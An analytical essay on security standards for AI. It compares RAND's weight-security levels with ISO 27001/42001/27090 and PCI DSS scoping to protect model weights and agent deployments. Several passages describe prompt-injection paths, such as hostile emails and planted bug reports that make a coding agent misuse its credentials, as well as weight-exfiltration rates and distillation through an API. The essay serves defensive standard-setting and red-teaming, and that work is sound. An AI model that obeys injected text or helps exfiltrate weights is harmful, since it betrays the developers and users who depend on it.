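RAND's own mapping to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework simply lists a category code from version 1.1 of the framework next to each group of measures. The code for data security, PR.DS, appears next to the encryption of stored weights, but also next to training on known attacks, blocking hostile inputs, and limiting queries per credential. A company could therefore do a great deal of work under PR.DS by encrypting its disks and still do nothing about hostile prompts.

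The codes aren't entirely consistent either. Physical security for the weights has the code PR.DS at SL1 and SL2, but ID.AM (asset management) at SL3. Guarding a data centre is much the same kind of work at every level, though the measures get stricter.

RAND provides the codes to help readers who already know the framework, and they do that well enough. It chose not to organize its measures by NIST's categories because it thought AI-specific ones would be clearer. The codes become a problem only if someone treats them as evidence that a company following the framework has reached one of RAND's levels.

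A different approach is to write one document that meets several sets of rules and to label the source of each passage. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this for the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it as the policy of an imaginary frontier developer. The November 2025 version has a key that marks which text derives from the Code or the EU's AI Act, which derives from SB 53, and which does not derive directly from any of them.

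These labels are useful because they show which parts are METR's own. In the August version, one risk tier covers models that can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the imaginary company must meet RAND's SL3 goal for protecting weights. A reader who followed the Code to METR's framework and then to RAND might conclude that the Code requires SL3, but METR states that the Code does not prescribe these tiers or their measures.

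METR also explains how it interpreted an unclear passage of the Code, and most tables have no room for such explanations. A table could also easily omit the conditions on a requirement. METR's framework, for example, requires robust security only for models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download.

METR warns that its framework may not fully comply with the rules it draws on. It also doesn't consider the framework state of the art or think it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could copy all of it, including the labels, and still have weak security. METR's task was also easier than joining RAND's levels to OWASP's lists. Both sets of rules METR drew on apply to the developers of powerful models, so it did not have to divide duties between a developer and a deployer.

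Mappings also need upkeep. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for developers of large models. Version 1.1 moved the profile's mapping to other standards and regulations into a separate document and added rules such as the final EU AI Act to the mapping. A separate document is easier to update, but someone still has to redo the affected rows whenever a mapped document changes.

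Chang and colleagues compare whole frameworks instead of single requirements. They rate each one "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | MITRE ATLAS | NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Lifecycle scope | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Partial |
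| Images, audio and other formats | No | Partial | No |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No |

Each framework gets a single "yes", which supports the claim that none of them covers everything. But the ratings aren't measurements, and "partial" could mean that a framework misses one attack in ten or nine in ten. The dimensions also closely follow the design goals of Cisco's own framework, and the "unified integration" dimension counts against any document meant to cover one subject well. A more convincing study would start from a list of attacks that someone else compiled, have several people independently check each framework against it, and report how often they agreed.

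### What crosswalks are good for

Despite these problems, a careful crosswalk can save a company from proving the same thing twice. RAND's SL3 requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code. The SL5 Standard uses NIST's control AC-3(2), which requires two people to authorize certain commands, with emphasis on operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys. Because these requirements overlap, an auditor could collect one set of approval records for both, then check whether the developer's list of commands includes code updates and whether one of the approvers for work on the weights holds the highest clearance, as the SL5 Standard requires.

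This works because the auditor knows what falls outside the overlap. A table with a column for that would be much more useful than one that only shows "intersects". It would also take longer to write, and Scarfone and colleagues are right that a very detailed mapping can take more time than its users' needs justify. For security claims that buyers rely on, though, what falls outside the overlap is usually where an attacker would get in.

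Crosswalks can also expose gaps if the people making them record the gaps, as Thiergart and colleagues did for their rules on secure buildings. Scarfone and colleagues encourage experts to report unclear wording and duplication they notice while mapping, so that these can be fixed in the next version of the standard.

An empty cell in a mapping table may mean that two items are unrelated, that the link was too weak to include, or that nobody looked. Scarfone and colleagues advise against exhaustive mappings in most cases because weak and indirect links would obscure the strong ones. A table joining weight security levels to threat catalogs would therefore need an explicit "no match" entry wherever a search had found nothing. For example, a search of OWASP's lists for RAND's physical attack routes would find no match.

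### How to test a mapping

A mapping preserves protection if a system that meets one requirement resists the relevant attacks about as well as a system that meets the other. Experts who compare requirements by their results are already trying to predict this. A red team could check some of their predictions:

1. Pick a sample of rows in which requirement A is supposedly equal to requirement B or a superset of it.
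2. Set up one system that meets A in the cheapest way an assessor would accept, and a second system that meets B.
3. Run the attacks that B should stop against both systems.
4. If the attacks succeed much more often against the first system, change the row to "intersects" and record what is missing.

The test should use the cheapest acceptable version of A, because companies under pressure to cut costs will tend to choose it. The comparison should be with a system that meets B, not a perfectly secure one, since even good filters miss some hostile text.

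A simple test could check a row that claimed AC-4(15) was equal to the SL5 Standard's version of it. One system would implement AC-4(15) by scanning incoming mail for malicious code, and the other would implement the SL5 version by screening mail for adversarial content. The red team would send both systems the same batch of hostile emails in plain English. The first system would probably let nearly all of them through. If the second blocked many more, the row would be wrong. If it did no better, the row might be accurate, but neither version would protect much against prompt injection.

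Rows about bribery, armed break-ins or tampered chips are harder to test this way. Two groups of experts could instead map those rows independently. Frequent disagreement would be a good reason not to rely on the table, although agreement wouldn't prove that it was right.

Rows on passwords, staff vetting and two-person approval would probably do well in such tests because these safeguards are well established, while rows on hostile inputs would probably do much worse. If so, a mapping table could reasonably join weight security levels and threat catalogs on conventional security, but an agent's defences against prompt injection would still need their own requirements and tests.

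## How the ISO 27001 family divides the work

Supporters of a shared base with separate parts can point to a large working example. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. They have added a family of related documents on cloud services, privacy and, since October 2026, attacks on AI. They also publish a related standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. In a thesis reviewing research on ISO/IEC 27001, Podrecca describes that standard as the fourth most widespread ISO certification.

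A developer could earn both the 27001 and the 42001 certificates while its weights remained easy for a foreign intelligence agency to steal, because neither standard specifies an attacker that the developer has to stop.

### What a 27001 certificate covers

Certifiers who audit against 27001 examine how an organization handles its security risks. In simplified form, the organization has to:

1. Set the scope, which can be the whole organization or only some of its functions or sections.
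2. Identify the risks within that scope, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and compare them with its own criteria for acceptable risk.
3. Decide how to treat each risk, and choose the controls it needs.
4. Compare its choices with the 93 controls in the standard's Annex A, to check that it hasn't overlooked a necessary one.
5. Write a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs, why it needs them and whether they are in place. The statement must also justify leaving out any control in Annex A.
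6. Get the person responsible for each risk to approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

For instance, a company whose staff all work from home could leave out some office security controls and explain in the statement that it has no offices.

An organization can treat a risk without reducing it. ISO/IEC 27006-1, ISO's rules for 27001 certifiers, lists seven options, including stopping the risky activity, sharing the risk through a contract, and "retaining the risk by informed choice" (ISO, 2024).

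Auditors don't have to accept every choice an organization makes. CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* explains that they consider where the organization drew the boundary, how it assessed its risks, and how its decisions relate to its treatment plan and Statement of Applicability. A developer that rated weight theft as likely and disastrous but listed no controls against it would probably fail the audit.

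But the developer does the rating. ISO associates information security risk with harm to "an organization", and a thief who used stolen weights to attack hospitals might do far more harm to the public than to the developer. ISO 27001 asks organizations to consider what customers, regulators and other interested parties require, so a developer can take harm to the public into account, but it has a lot of freedom in deciding how much that harm counts. RAND chose fixed levels largely to avoid giving developers this freedom.

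### Which standards lead to a certificate

Only some of the family's documents contain requirements that a certifier can audit. The others give advice.

| Standard | Subject | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Managing information security | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27002:2022 | Explanations of the controls in 27001's Annex A | No, guidance |
| ISO/IEC 27017 and 27018 | Cloud services; personal data in public clouds | No, guidance, although a 27001 certificate may refer to them |
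| ISO/IEC 27701:2025 | Managing privacy | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 | Attacks on AI systems | No, guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Managing AI | Yes |

The cloud standard, 27017, works much like a NIST overlay. It takes controls from 27002, explains how they apply to cloud services, and adds a few of its own.

ISO first published its privacy standard, 27701, in 2019 as an extension of 27001, so a company needed the security system first. Since the 2025 edition, a company can have its privacy system certified separately. This probably suits companies that care mainly about privacy, but a buyer can no longer assume that a supplier with a privacy certificate also meets 27001. A standard for agents could become separate from its base standard in the same way if many deployers wanted only the agent certificate.

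The family also needs steady maintenance. ISO revised 27001 and 27002 in 2022, and matching rules for certifiers followed in March 2024. ISO (2025) has since drafted a new edition of 27000, the family's overview, which went to a formal vote in spring 2026. In February 2026, ISO (2026) published separate guidance on using its existing standards within a cybersecurity framework. ISO has permanent committees for this work, but nobody has taken on the same job for RAND's levels, the SL5 Standard and NIST's overlays.

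### What 42001 adds for AI

ISO 42001 applies to organizations that provide, develop or use AI, so a developer and its email customer could both seek a certificate. It follows ISO's common template for management system standards, so it has the same main clauses as 27001, from leadership and planning to evaluation and improvement. A company that already runs internal audits for 27001 can largely reuse the process.

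ISO 42001 also requires a risk assessment and a Statement of Applicability, but it has its own Annex A, with 38 controls in nine groups. The groups cover subjects such as policies, data, the life cycle of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers, but none is specifically about security. ISO's introduction to the rules for 42001 certifiers (2025) mentions information and cyber security as one of the standard's subjects, along with data quality, ethics and the validation of algorithms. A developer would still need 27001 or something similar for most of the work of protecting weights.

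Unlike ISO 27001, ISO 42001 explicitly requires an organization to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. This makes it harder for a developer to ignore harm to the public, but the developer still decides how much protection is enough.

ISO and IEC's security committee wrote the rules for 27001 certifiers, and their AI committee wrote the rules for 42001 certifiers. The common template lets the committees work separately and still produce standards that a company can follow together. Specialists in weight security and specialists in agents could probably work separately in the same way.

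### What ISO requires of 42001 certifiers

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for 42001 certifiers, in July 2025. NABCB, the Indian accreditation board that assesses certifiers, reproduces many of these rules in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

Certification normally follows a three-year cycle. Auditors first study the design of the management system and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit. They then check that the system works and that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They return at least once in each of the next two years, and the company needs a new certification audit in the third year.

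A certifier may combine the ISO 42001 audit with one for ISO 27001 if the combined audit meets all the 42001 requirements and is no less thorough. The company can also combine its documents, as long as auditors can clearly identify the AI management system and how it connects to the others. A developer could therefore show one set of staff training records for both certificates.

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, which may fall within those four, and 24 hours of audit training. Team leaders normally need experience of three 42001 audits, but until 2027 three 27001 audits are enough. This exception is understandable for a new standard, since someone has to lead the first audits, but it means that the leader of a developer's first 42001 audit may know security management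 much better than AI.

The audit team as a whole must also know about information security where it applies, but NABCB's checklist doesn't require experience attacking AI systems. A qualified team might therefore be unable to tell whether the developer's planned tests for prompt injection were any good, unless it brought in a technical expert.

The independence rules are stricter. Certifiers may not advise their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and they may not outsource the audits.

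The certificate has to identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on. It must also state that it doesn't authorize the company to label products, processes or services. The developer could say that it has a certified AI management system, but not that its email assistant is ISO-certified. ISO allows a separate product certification scheme to use the 42001 certificate as evidence, to avoid repeating tests. The audit doesn't check legal compliance, so the certificate doesn't by itself show that a company has met its duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

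### The new guidance on attacks

ISO/IEC 27090 covers both weight theft and prompt injection. ISO (2026) published it on October 14, 2026, for organizations that develop or use AI. Work on it began in 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on the independent specialist site ISO27001security.

ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including model stealing, prompt injection and data poisoning. It spends about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to the assets they threaten and to stages in an AI system's life. Another covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. A developer could use the standard to make sure its risk assessment included both weight theft and prompt injection. Like OWASP's lists, however, it has no pass mark.

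ISO27001security criticizes 27090 for largely disregarding insiders, as well as accidents such as design flaws. That would be a serious gap in a standalone standard for protecting weights, because a dishonest employee may be able to reach them more easily than an outsider. It matters less here because 27002 already has controls on vetting staff and limiting their access. A separate standard can reasonably leave out what the base standard covers, as long as readers know they need both.

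### One developer, two certificates

Suppose a developer trains a model, sells access to it through an API, and sells a finished email assistant. It wants both certificates and arranges a combined audit. The table gives examples of how the developer could leave out or accept each threat. These examples are inferred from ISO's rules, and an auditor might reject some of them.

| | Weight theft | Prompt injection |
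|---|---|---|
| Left out under 27001 | The scope covers the API service but not the research cluster, where other copies of the weights are | The scope covers company servers and staff accounts but not the assistant |
| Accepted under 27001 | The developer defends against criminals and retains the risk of theft by a state | The developer uses a filter and retains the risk of attacks that get past it |
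| Left out under 42001 | The scope covers the assistant, which runs on another company's model in this version | The scope covers model development but not the assistant |
| Accepted under 42001 | The developer judges that a thief would gain little over models that anyone can download | The developer limits the assistant's default permissions and makes customers responsible by contract if they widen them |

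According to NABCB's checklist, 42001 certifiers must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so if the assistant is in scope, the developer can't simply omit prompt injection. The risk assessment must also cover connections to services partly outside the scope, such as shared facilities on which the AI system runs.

Under ISO 27001, organizations must similarly consider how activities inside the scope depend on those outside it. The developer might keep its research cluster out of scope, but it would have to address the point where weights move from that cluster to the API servers. The copies on those servers would stay in scope.

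Accepting a threat is easier. Say the developer estimates that defending its weights against a state would cost $500 million, and that a theft would cost it $200 million in lost sales. Even if theft were certain, a manager could sign a statement accepting the risk, and this might be consistent with the company's criteria. The estimate would leave out most of the harm to everyone else. The impact assessment under 42001 should bring that harm to the manager's attention, but 42001 doesn't limit how much of it the company may accept.

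Each team could also assume that the other is handling a risk. The 27001 team might treat prompt injection as a problem with the model's behaviour and leave it to the 42001 team, who might treat it as a security problem and leave it to the 27001 team. In a combined audit, the same auditors can read both risk assessments and notice that neither team has taken responsibility.

If the developer succeeds, it gets two certificates. A competitor that had implemented every control in RAND's SL3 could get the same two, and a buyer comparing the certificates would see no difference in which attackers the two companies could stop.

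The buyer can learn more from the stated scope. A hypothetical scope of "operation of the API" would cover less than "training, storage and operation of all models". Certifiers must disclose a client's scope on request, although they can limit access in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. The buyer can also ask the developer for the version of the Statement of Applicability cited on the certificate. The developer may refuse, since a detailed list of its defences could help an attacker.

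A developer that wanted its certificate to mean more could add stricter controls to its statement. ISO lets 42001 auditors compare a company's controls with some from outside Annex A, so the developer could ask them to include RAND's SL3 controls. They could then check, for example, that two people approve each change to sensitive code. The auditors would check a sample of records, and passing wouldn't prove that the developer could stop a crime syndicate from stealing the weights.

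### Whether certification reduces breaches

Most of the evidence on 27001 concerns its commercial effects. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 public announcements of firms' certification and found that share prices rose more than otherwise expected, a statistically significant effect. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) used share prices to study 76 certifications under 27001 and 145 under Cyber Essentials, a simpler UK scheme.

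Rising share prices are weak evidence of better security. Investors may expect a certified firm to win more contracts, which could happen even if the certificate did nothing to stop attackers. In an online experiment with 202 participants, a 27001 certificate softened investors' reactions to a data breach, which helps the firm but not the people whose data was stolen.

The evidence for security controls themselves is better. Survey data from Israeli firms suggest that adopting more controls reduces the chance of a breach, even after accounting for the tendency of firms to invest in security because they have been breached. So 27001 plausibly helps when it gets a company to adopt controls it would otherwise have skipped. The data give less reason to think it helps a company that already had the controls and only needed the paperwork.

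There doesn't seem to be a convincing study of whether certification itself reduces breaches. Comparing certified with uncertified firms could mislead in either direction. Firms that seek certificates may have been more careful to begin with, or they may hold more valuable data and attract more attackers. They may also be better at noticing breaches, which would make them look worse.

A better study could use a rule that requires certificates only for contracts above a certain value. Researchers could compare breaches at firms with contracts just above and just below that value, ideally using insurance claims, since firms don't disclose every breach. Even this study would show little about states stealing model weights, which rarely appears in public records and which few ordinary firms have to worry about.

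### How far the precedent goes

The ISO family is good evidence that separate standards can work. ISO added 42001 without rewriting 27001, and companies can combine the audits. It later added 27090, which is guidance, without changing what either certificate requires. If a new kind of attack on agents appeared, ISO could revise 27090 and leave the certification requirements as they were.

The ISO example is less helpful for deciding which safeguards the parts should share. 27001 and 42001 mainly share a process for managing risk, and each has its own list of controls. A common base for weights and agents would also need to specify safeguards, such as narrow permissions and two-person approval. The cloud standard is a closer model for this, because it builds on controls that 27002 already explains.

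ISO lets each organization decide which risks to accept. A standard for frontier weights could keep ISO's structure but limit that choice, so that a developer claiming SL3 could not simply accept the risk of theft by a crime syndicate.

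## PCI DSS scoping and segmentation as a model for protecting weights

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets strict security rules for shops that take card payments, but the rules apply only to the parts of the business that could expose card data. PCI DSS defines this scope, and a shop can shrink it only by changing how its systems work, whereas ISO 27001 lets an organization choose its own scope. Card companies and the banks that handle shops' payments decide who has to comply.

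A standard for weights could work the same way. Its strictest rules would apply only to the servers that hold the weights and anything that could compromise them.

### What counts as in scope

PCI DSS protects account data, which includes card numbers, cardholders' names, and secrets such as PINs. A company that stores, processes or transmits card numbers has a cardholder data environment (CDE). The CDE consists of the systems, people and processes that handle account data, plus any systems with unrestricted connections to those systems.

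PCI DSS scope extends beyond the cardholder data environment (CDE). The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017), an optional guide to an earlier version of the standard, sorts systems into three categories. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Category | What puts a system there | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | It handles account data, or shares a network segment with a system that does | A payment terminal |
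| Connected or security-affecting | It can reach the CDE, directly or through another system, or it affects the CDE's security | The server that checks staff logins |
| Out of scope | It meets none of the criteria above and cannot reach the CDE through an in-scope system | A stockroom computer on an isolated network |

Under PCI DSS, a system is out of scope only if it couldn't affect the security of account data even after an attacker had taken it over. The PCI Security Standards Council advises companies to assume that everything is in scope until they have verified otherwise. A system that fits two scoping categories belongs to the higher one.

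Not every rule applies to every system in scope. The login server, for example, doesn't need to follow the rules on storing card numbers if it stores none.

### Segmentation and its tests

On a flat network, where nothing separates the computers, a single payment terminal brings the whole network into scope. Segmentation separates the cardholder data environment (CDE) from the rest of the network. PCI DSS doesn't require companies to segment their networks, but doing so can make both the controls and the assessment cheaper.

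A firewall that only limits traffic does not take a system out of scope. If the back office can still send one approved kind of message to the CDE, it counts as connected. The Council allows such connections, but the company has to secure both ends.

Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, was still current when the Council asked for comments on it two years later, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). It contains two main checks on the boundary:

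- **Scope review (requirement 12.5.2).** At least once a year, and after any significant change, the company traces where account data goes, including into backups. It lists every system that could affect the CDE and justifies each environment that it leaves out.
- **Segmentation test (requirement 11.4.5).** At least once a year, and after any change to the barriers, testers try to get through them from the systems that are supposedly out of scope.

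Service providers have to confirm their PCI DSS scope and test their segmentation every six months, under requirements 12.5.2.1 and 11.4.6 respectively, because their networks tend to be more complex and change more often.

The scope review matters because data ends up in unexpected places. In an article on an earlier version of the standard, the trade publication Digital Transactions reported that assessors had found card data in the inventory and human resources sections of networks whose payment section was supposedly isolated. The Council now suggests searching for card numbers in places such as error logs. A developer could also search for stray copies of its weights, which might be easier to find than 16-digit card numbers because the files can take up a terabyte.

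### Tokens, PINs and software

A shop can also reduce its scope by getting rid of card numbers. In tokenization, it replaces each number with a substitute called a token. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011) describe a typical process:

1. The shop's software sends a card number and its own credentials to a tokenization system.
2. The system checks the credentials.
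3. It creates a token and stores it with the card number in a secure vault.
4. It sends the token back, and the shop keeps that instead of the number.

A thief who steals only the tokens gets nothing of value. The vault, the encryption keys and anything that can exchange a token for a card number stay in scope. Out-of-scope systems must not hold credentials for the tokenization system or any other part of the cardholder data environment (CDE), which is a useful rule for AI agents.

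The Council has separate standards for several related subjects, and some of them reduce the work that PCI DSS requires:

| Subject | Separate standard | Effect on the work under PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|
| PINs | PIN Transaction Security requirements | They don't replace PCI DSS, which still bans most companies from storing PINs after a payment is authorized |
| Encryption | Point-to-point encryption (P2PE) | An approved product can greatly reduce the number of requirements that apply to a shop |
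| Payment software | Secure Software Standard and Secure Software Lifecycle Standard | Software developed under either helps a company meet requirement 6, on secure software |
| Token services | Requirements for certain token service providers | The provider has to meet them in addition to PCI DSS |

None of these exempts a shop from PCI DSS. An assessor still has to check that the shop has set up its approved software properly, and looks more closely if someone has customized it. Hiring a compliant service provider doesn't make a shop compliant either.

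Under Requirement 12.8.5, the shop must record which requirements the provider handles, which the shop handles and which they share. The Council considers it "inevitable" that without this shared understanding, each will assume that some task is the other's job. The developer and the email customer could use the same kind of record to show that the developer protects the weights and the customer decides whether the assistant may write to strangers.

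The payment standards are therefore a good precedent for a shared structure with separate parts and explicit rules on how work under one part counts towards another. They also have a single council that maintains them all, and card companies that can make shops comply. AI security lacks both advantages, because RAND, NIST and OWASP have no common owner and none of them can stop a developer from doing business.

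### What the boundary missed at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target. They got in with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor and later put malware on the payment terminals. Target said it had received its PCI DSS certification that September.

By the definitions above, any system from which the thieves could reach the terminals was in scope, even one used by a refrigeration contractor. The contractor's access would have been easy to treat as irrelevant because its work had nothing to do with card data. Either someone drew the boundary in the wrong place or the barriers didn't hold, and certification a couple of months earlier didn't prevent the theft.

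The Council has since described attacks that begin in supposedly out-of-scope systems as common. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, Troy Leach explains that attackers often choose these systems because companies monitor them less and protect them with fewer controls. A strict standard with a narrow scope can therefore make the systems just outside it more attractive to attackers. A weight standard would need at least some basic rules for those systems, and a shared base could supply them.

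Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only about 28% of organizations had maintained full compliance with PCI DSS in 2019. A yearly certificate is therefore fairly weak evidence of compliance during the rest of the year. Missing a single requirement is enough to fail, though, so the other organizations were not necessarily easy to breach.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard's closest equivalent to the CDE is the weight enclave, an isolated zone for the systems that need direct access to protected weights. Training, fine-tuning and running the model happen there. The rest of the SL5 Network surrounds the enclaves and lets researchers and AI models run experiments without direct access to the weights.

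| | PCI DSS | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Cardholder data environment | Weight enclave |
| Isolation | Optional, but a flat network is entirely in scope | Mandatory |
| Location | As many sites as the company needs | One facility for each enclave |
| Code | Rules for developing and maintaining software securely | Only code that the developer has tested and signed |
| Outbound data | Necessary traffic, at any speed | A hardware cap on speed |

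A developer may have several enclaves, but may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large to send under the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. They also haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack.

The rule on signed code prevents anyone from trying out a program inside an enclave. The AI chips check each signature before they run anything. An attacker might still combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and current chips cannot prevent this. One possible defence is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order.

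The cap is a backstop in case all of this fails.

### How long a model would take to leave

Thiergart and colleagues don't give a value for the cap, so suppose it is 1 megabit (a million bits) per second and the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief who used the entire cap would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy them out. The table gives the times for other caps, and for a thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, which may reduce the model's quality.

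| Cap per second | Full copy | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 megabits | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

A thief who wanted to hide among normal traffic would need longer. But if two enclaves held the same model, the thief could take half from each and finish in half the time, so the developer should set the cap for all copies of a model combined.

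A bandwidth cap would be much less useful for card data. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy out the 40 million card numbers stolen from Target in about 85 minutes. In this respect, weights are easier to protect than card data.

The cap works less well when a model serves many customers. If 24,000 accounts each receive 100 tokens per second, and each token takes up about four bytes, the answers need about 77 megabits per second. At that speed, an attacker could extract a terabyte in 29 hours. Compressing the text would help, as would removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave, which Thiergart and colleagues suggest. But a popular service would probably still need a cap too high to offer much protection. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers need other controls if the weights aren't much larger than the outputs.

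### Classifying a developer's systems

Suppose a developer stores its weights on a server cluster, sells access to the model through an API, and gives its engineers a coding agent. The table applies the Council's three categories to this developer, with weights in place of card data.

| System | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weight servers | Core | They store the weights and run the model |
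| Inference gateway, which passes customers' requests to the model | Connected | It communicates with the weight servers |
| Key store | Security-affecting | Its keys can decrypt the weights |
| Coding agent with cluster credentials | Connected | It can start jobs on the weight servers |
| Customer's chatbot | Out of scope | It can send text and receive answers, but cannot reach files or run commands on the cluster |

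The key store could become part of the core if it shared a network segment with the weight servers. Either way, encrypting the weights would do little to protect them if the developer neglected the key store.

The chatbot is hard to classify because its gateway exists to connect customers to the core, and under the 2017 guidance a connected system must not provide a path between the core and anything out of scope. Read literally, this would bring every customer into scope, which would be absurd. A weight standard would have to distinguish a path that carries only prompts and answers from one that lets someone run code or read files. The developer would have to test that the gateway carries only prompts and answers.

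Segmentation wouldn't stop distillation, which uses the permitted path, so the gateway would still need monitoring like SL3's.

### When an agent's permissions widen the scope

The coding agent could bring much more into scope than the computer it runs on:

1. The agent's credentials let it start jobs on the weight servers, so the agent is in scope.
2. The agent reads bug reports on a public website. A hostile report might make it misuse those credentials, as happened with Cline's publishing credentials, so the website can affect the security of the weights.
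3. If the agent can also search the web, anyone who publishes a page might be able to do the same.

By this reasoning, the whole internet would be in scope. PCI DSS avoids this result for ordinary systems by treating the internet as an untrusted network that companies must protect themselves against. That works reasonably well when a firewall can block unwanted connections, but less well when the attack is ordinary text that the agent is supposed to read.

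Taking away the agent's credentials is more practical. In one of the Council's examples, an administrator manages the CDE from a workstation on the ordinary office network, but can reach it only through a tightly controlled intermediate computer, or jump box. The workstation is in scope, but the jump box keeps the rest of the office out of scope.

The equivalent for the coding agent would be to let it propose code but not run it on the cluster. A person would review and sign each change, and the weight servers would accept only signed code. The bug reports could then be out of scope, as long as the reviewers caught malicious changes. The developer should test whether they do, just as a shop tests its firewalls. A red team could plant hostile bug reports, let the agent write the code, and count how often reviewers signed harmful code.

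A yearly scope review would be too slow for agents. *PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation Guidance for Modern Network Architectures* (2024) warns that constantly changing cloud systems make segmentation harder to maintain, and an engineer can give an agent a new credential in seconds. A weight standard could count every new tool or credential for an agent as a significant change. Better still, software could produce a daily list of the people, programs and agents that can reach the weight servers.

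The email assistant stays outside the weight boundary no matter how many mailboxes it can read. Its owner could use the same scoping method, but would have to draw a different boundary, centred on the private mail and the assistant. Weights and agents can therefore share a scoping method without having to meet the same requirements.

### How weights differ from card numbers

A shop can replace card numbers with tokens because someone else holds the real numbers and uses them when necessary. A developer can't replace a model's weights this way, because some computer has to load the real weights and calculate with them to answer a customer's question. The developer can reduce the number of places that hold the weights but can't reduce it to zero.

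A customer's API key is a little like a token, though, since a thief can't use it to copy the weights directly and the developer can cancel it. Encryption also helps with stored copies. Under PCI DSS, a backup company that holds only encrypted card data and can't decrypt it may be able to leave that data out of its scope, although it is still responsible for controlling access to the storage. A similar rule would make sense for backups of weights.

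The more serious difference is that a developer can't cancel stolen weights. When a bank cancels a stolen card and issues a new one, the old number soon becomes nearly worthless. Even if a developer trains a better model, the thief can keep using the old one and give copies to others.

The payment industry can therefore tolerate some failures that a frontier developer can't. Banks can replace any affected cards if a yearly test finds a hole in a shop's segmentation, but if a developer finds such a hole months after moving its best model into an enclave, the weights may already have been stolen. A weight standard should require the developer to test the boundary before the weights arrive and repeat the test much more often than once a year.

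## What an auditor can check

A developer can test its own enclave, but buyers and regulators usually must rely on an outside auditor. The auditor may confirm that the company has a process for handling a risk, that a control works, or that the system would withstand a given attacker. The table applies these three claims to SL3's rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code.

| Claim | Example | Evidence | How the auditor can be wrong |
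|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Someone regularly reviews the approval rule | Policies, minutes, interviews | The staff follow the process and make bad decisions |
| Control | Two people approve every change | Approval records; a trial change with only one approval | Some changes bypass the approval system, or approvers don't read them |
| Resistance | A crime syndicate couldn't slip in code that leaks the weights | Attempts by a red team; a review of the design | The real attacker is more skilled, or uses a route nobody tried |

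ISO certificates mostly support claims about an organization's processes, while PCI assessments mostly concern its controls. A buyer who reads either as a claim about resistance to attack is relying on something the auditor didn't confirm.

Auditors usually check controls by sampling. Suppose 1% of code changes never got a second approval. An auditor who checks 40 changes at random has about a 67% chance of missing the problem. Using software to check every record easily avoids this. It's harder to find a change that an administrator made directly on a server, because the approval system has no record of it. The auditor would have to compare the running software with the approved version.

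Tests of resistance are much more informative when the system fails, because a red team that reaches the weights has shown that it can be done, while one that doesn't may have been unlucky, short of time or not good enough.

### What testers can establish about weight levels

A developer that says it is at SL4 may mean that it has the measures on RAND's list, or that it could stop the attackers RAND uses to define the level. An auditor can check much of the list, for example by counting the people who can copy the weights. But RAND didn't intend the list as a compliance regime, and a developer that had every measure on it would have shown only that its controls work, not that they would stop those attackers.

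RAND relied on expert judgment to match security measures to attackers. Its scores for what each class of attacker can do are rounded averages of experts' opinions, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack routes. The experts could challenge each other's scores at workshops, which probably removed some mistakes, but an auditor can't verify the scores by visiting a developer.

A red team can imitate the weaker attackers fairly well. The table compares a team of five testers working for six weeks (30 person-weeks) with RAND's attacker definitions. It treats "several months" as four months and "years" as three years.

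| Attacker | Person-weeks of work | Compared with the test |
|---|---|---|
| OC3: ten professionals, several months | About 170 | 6 times as much |
| OC4: 100 specialists, a year | About 5,200 | 170 times as much |
| OC5: 1,000 specialists, years | About 156,000 | 5,200 times as much |

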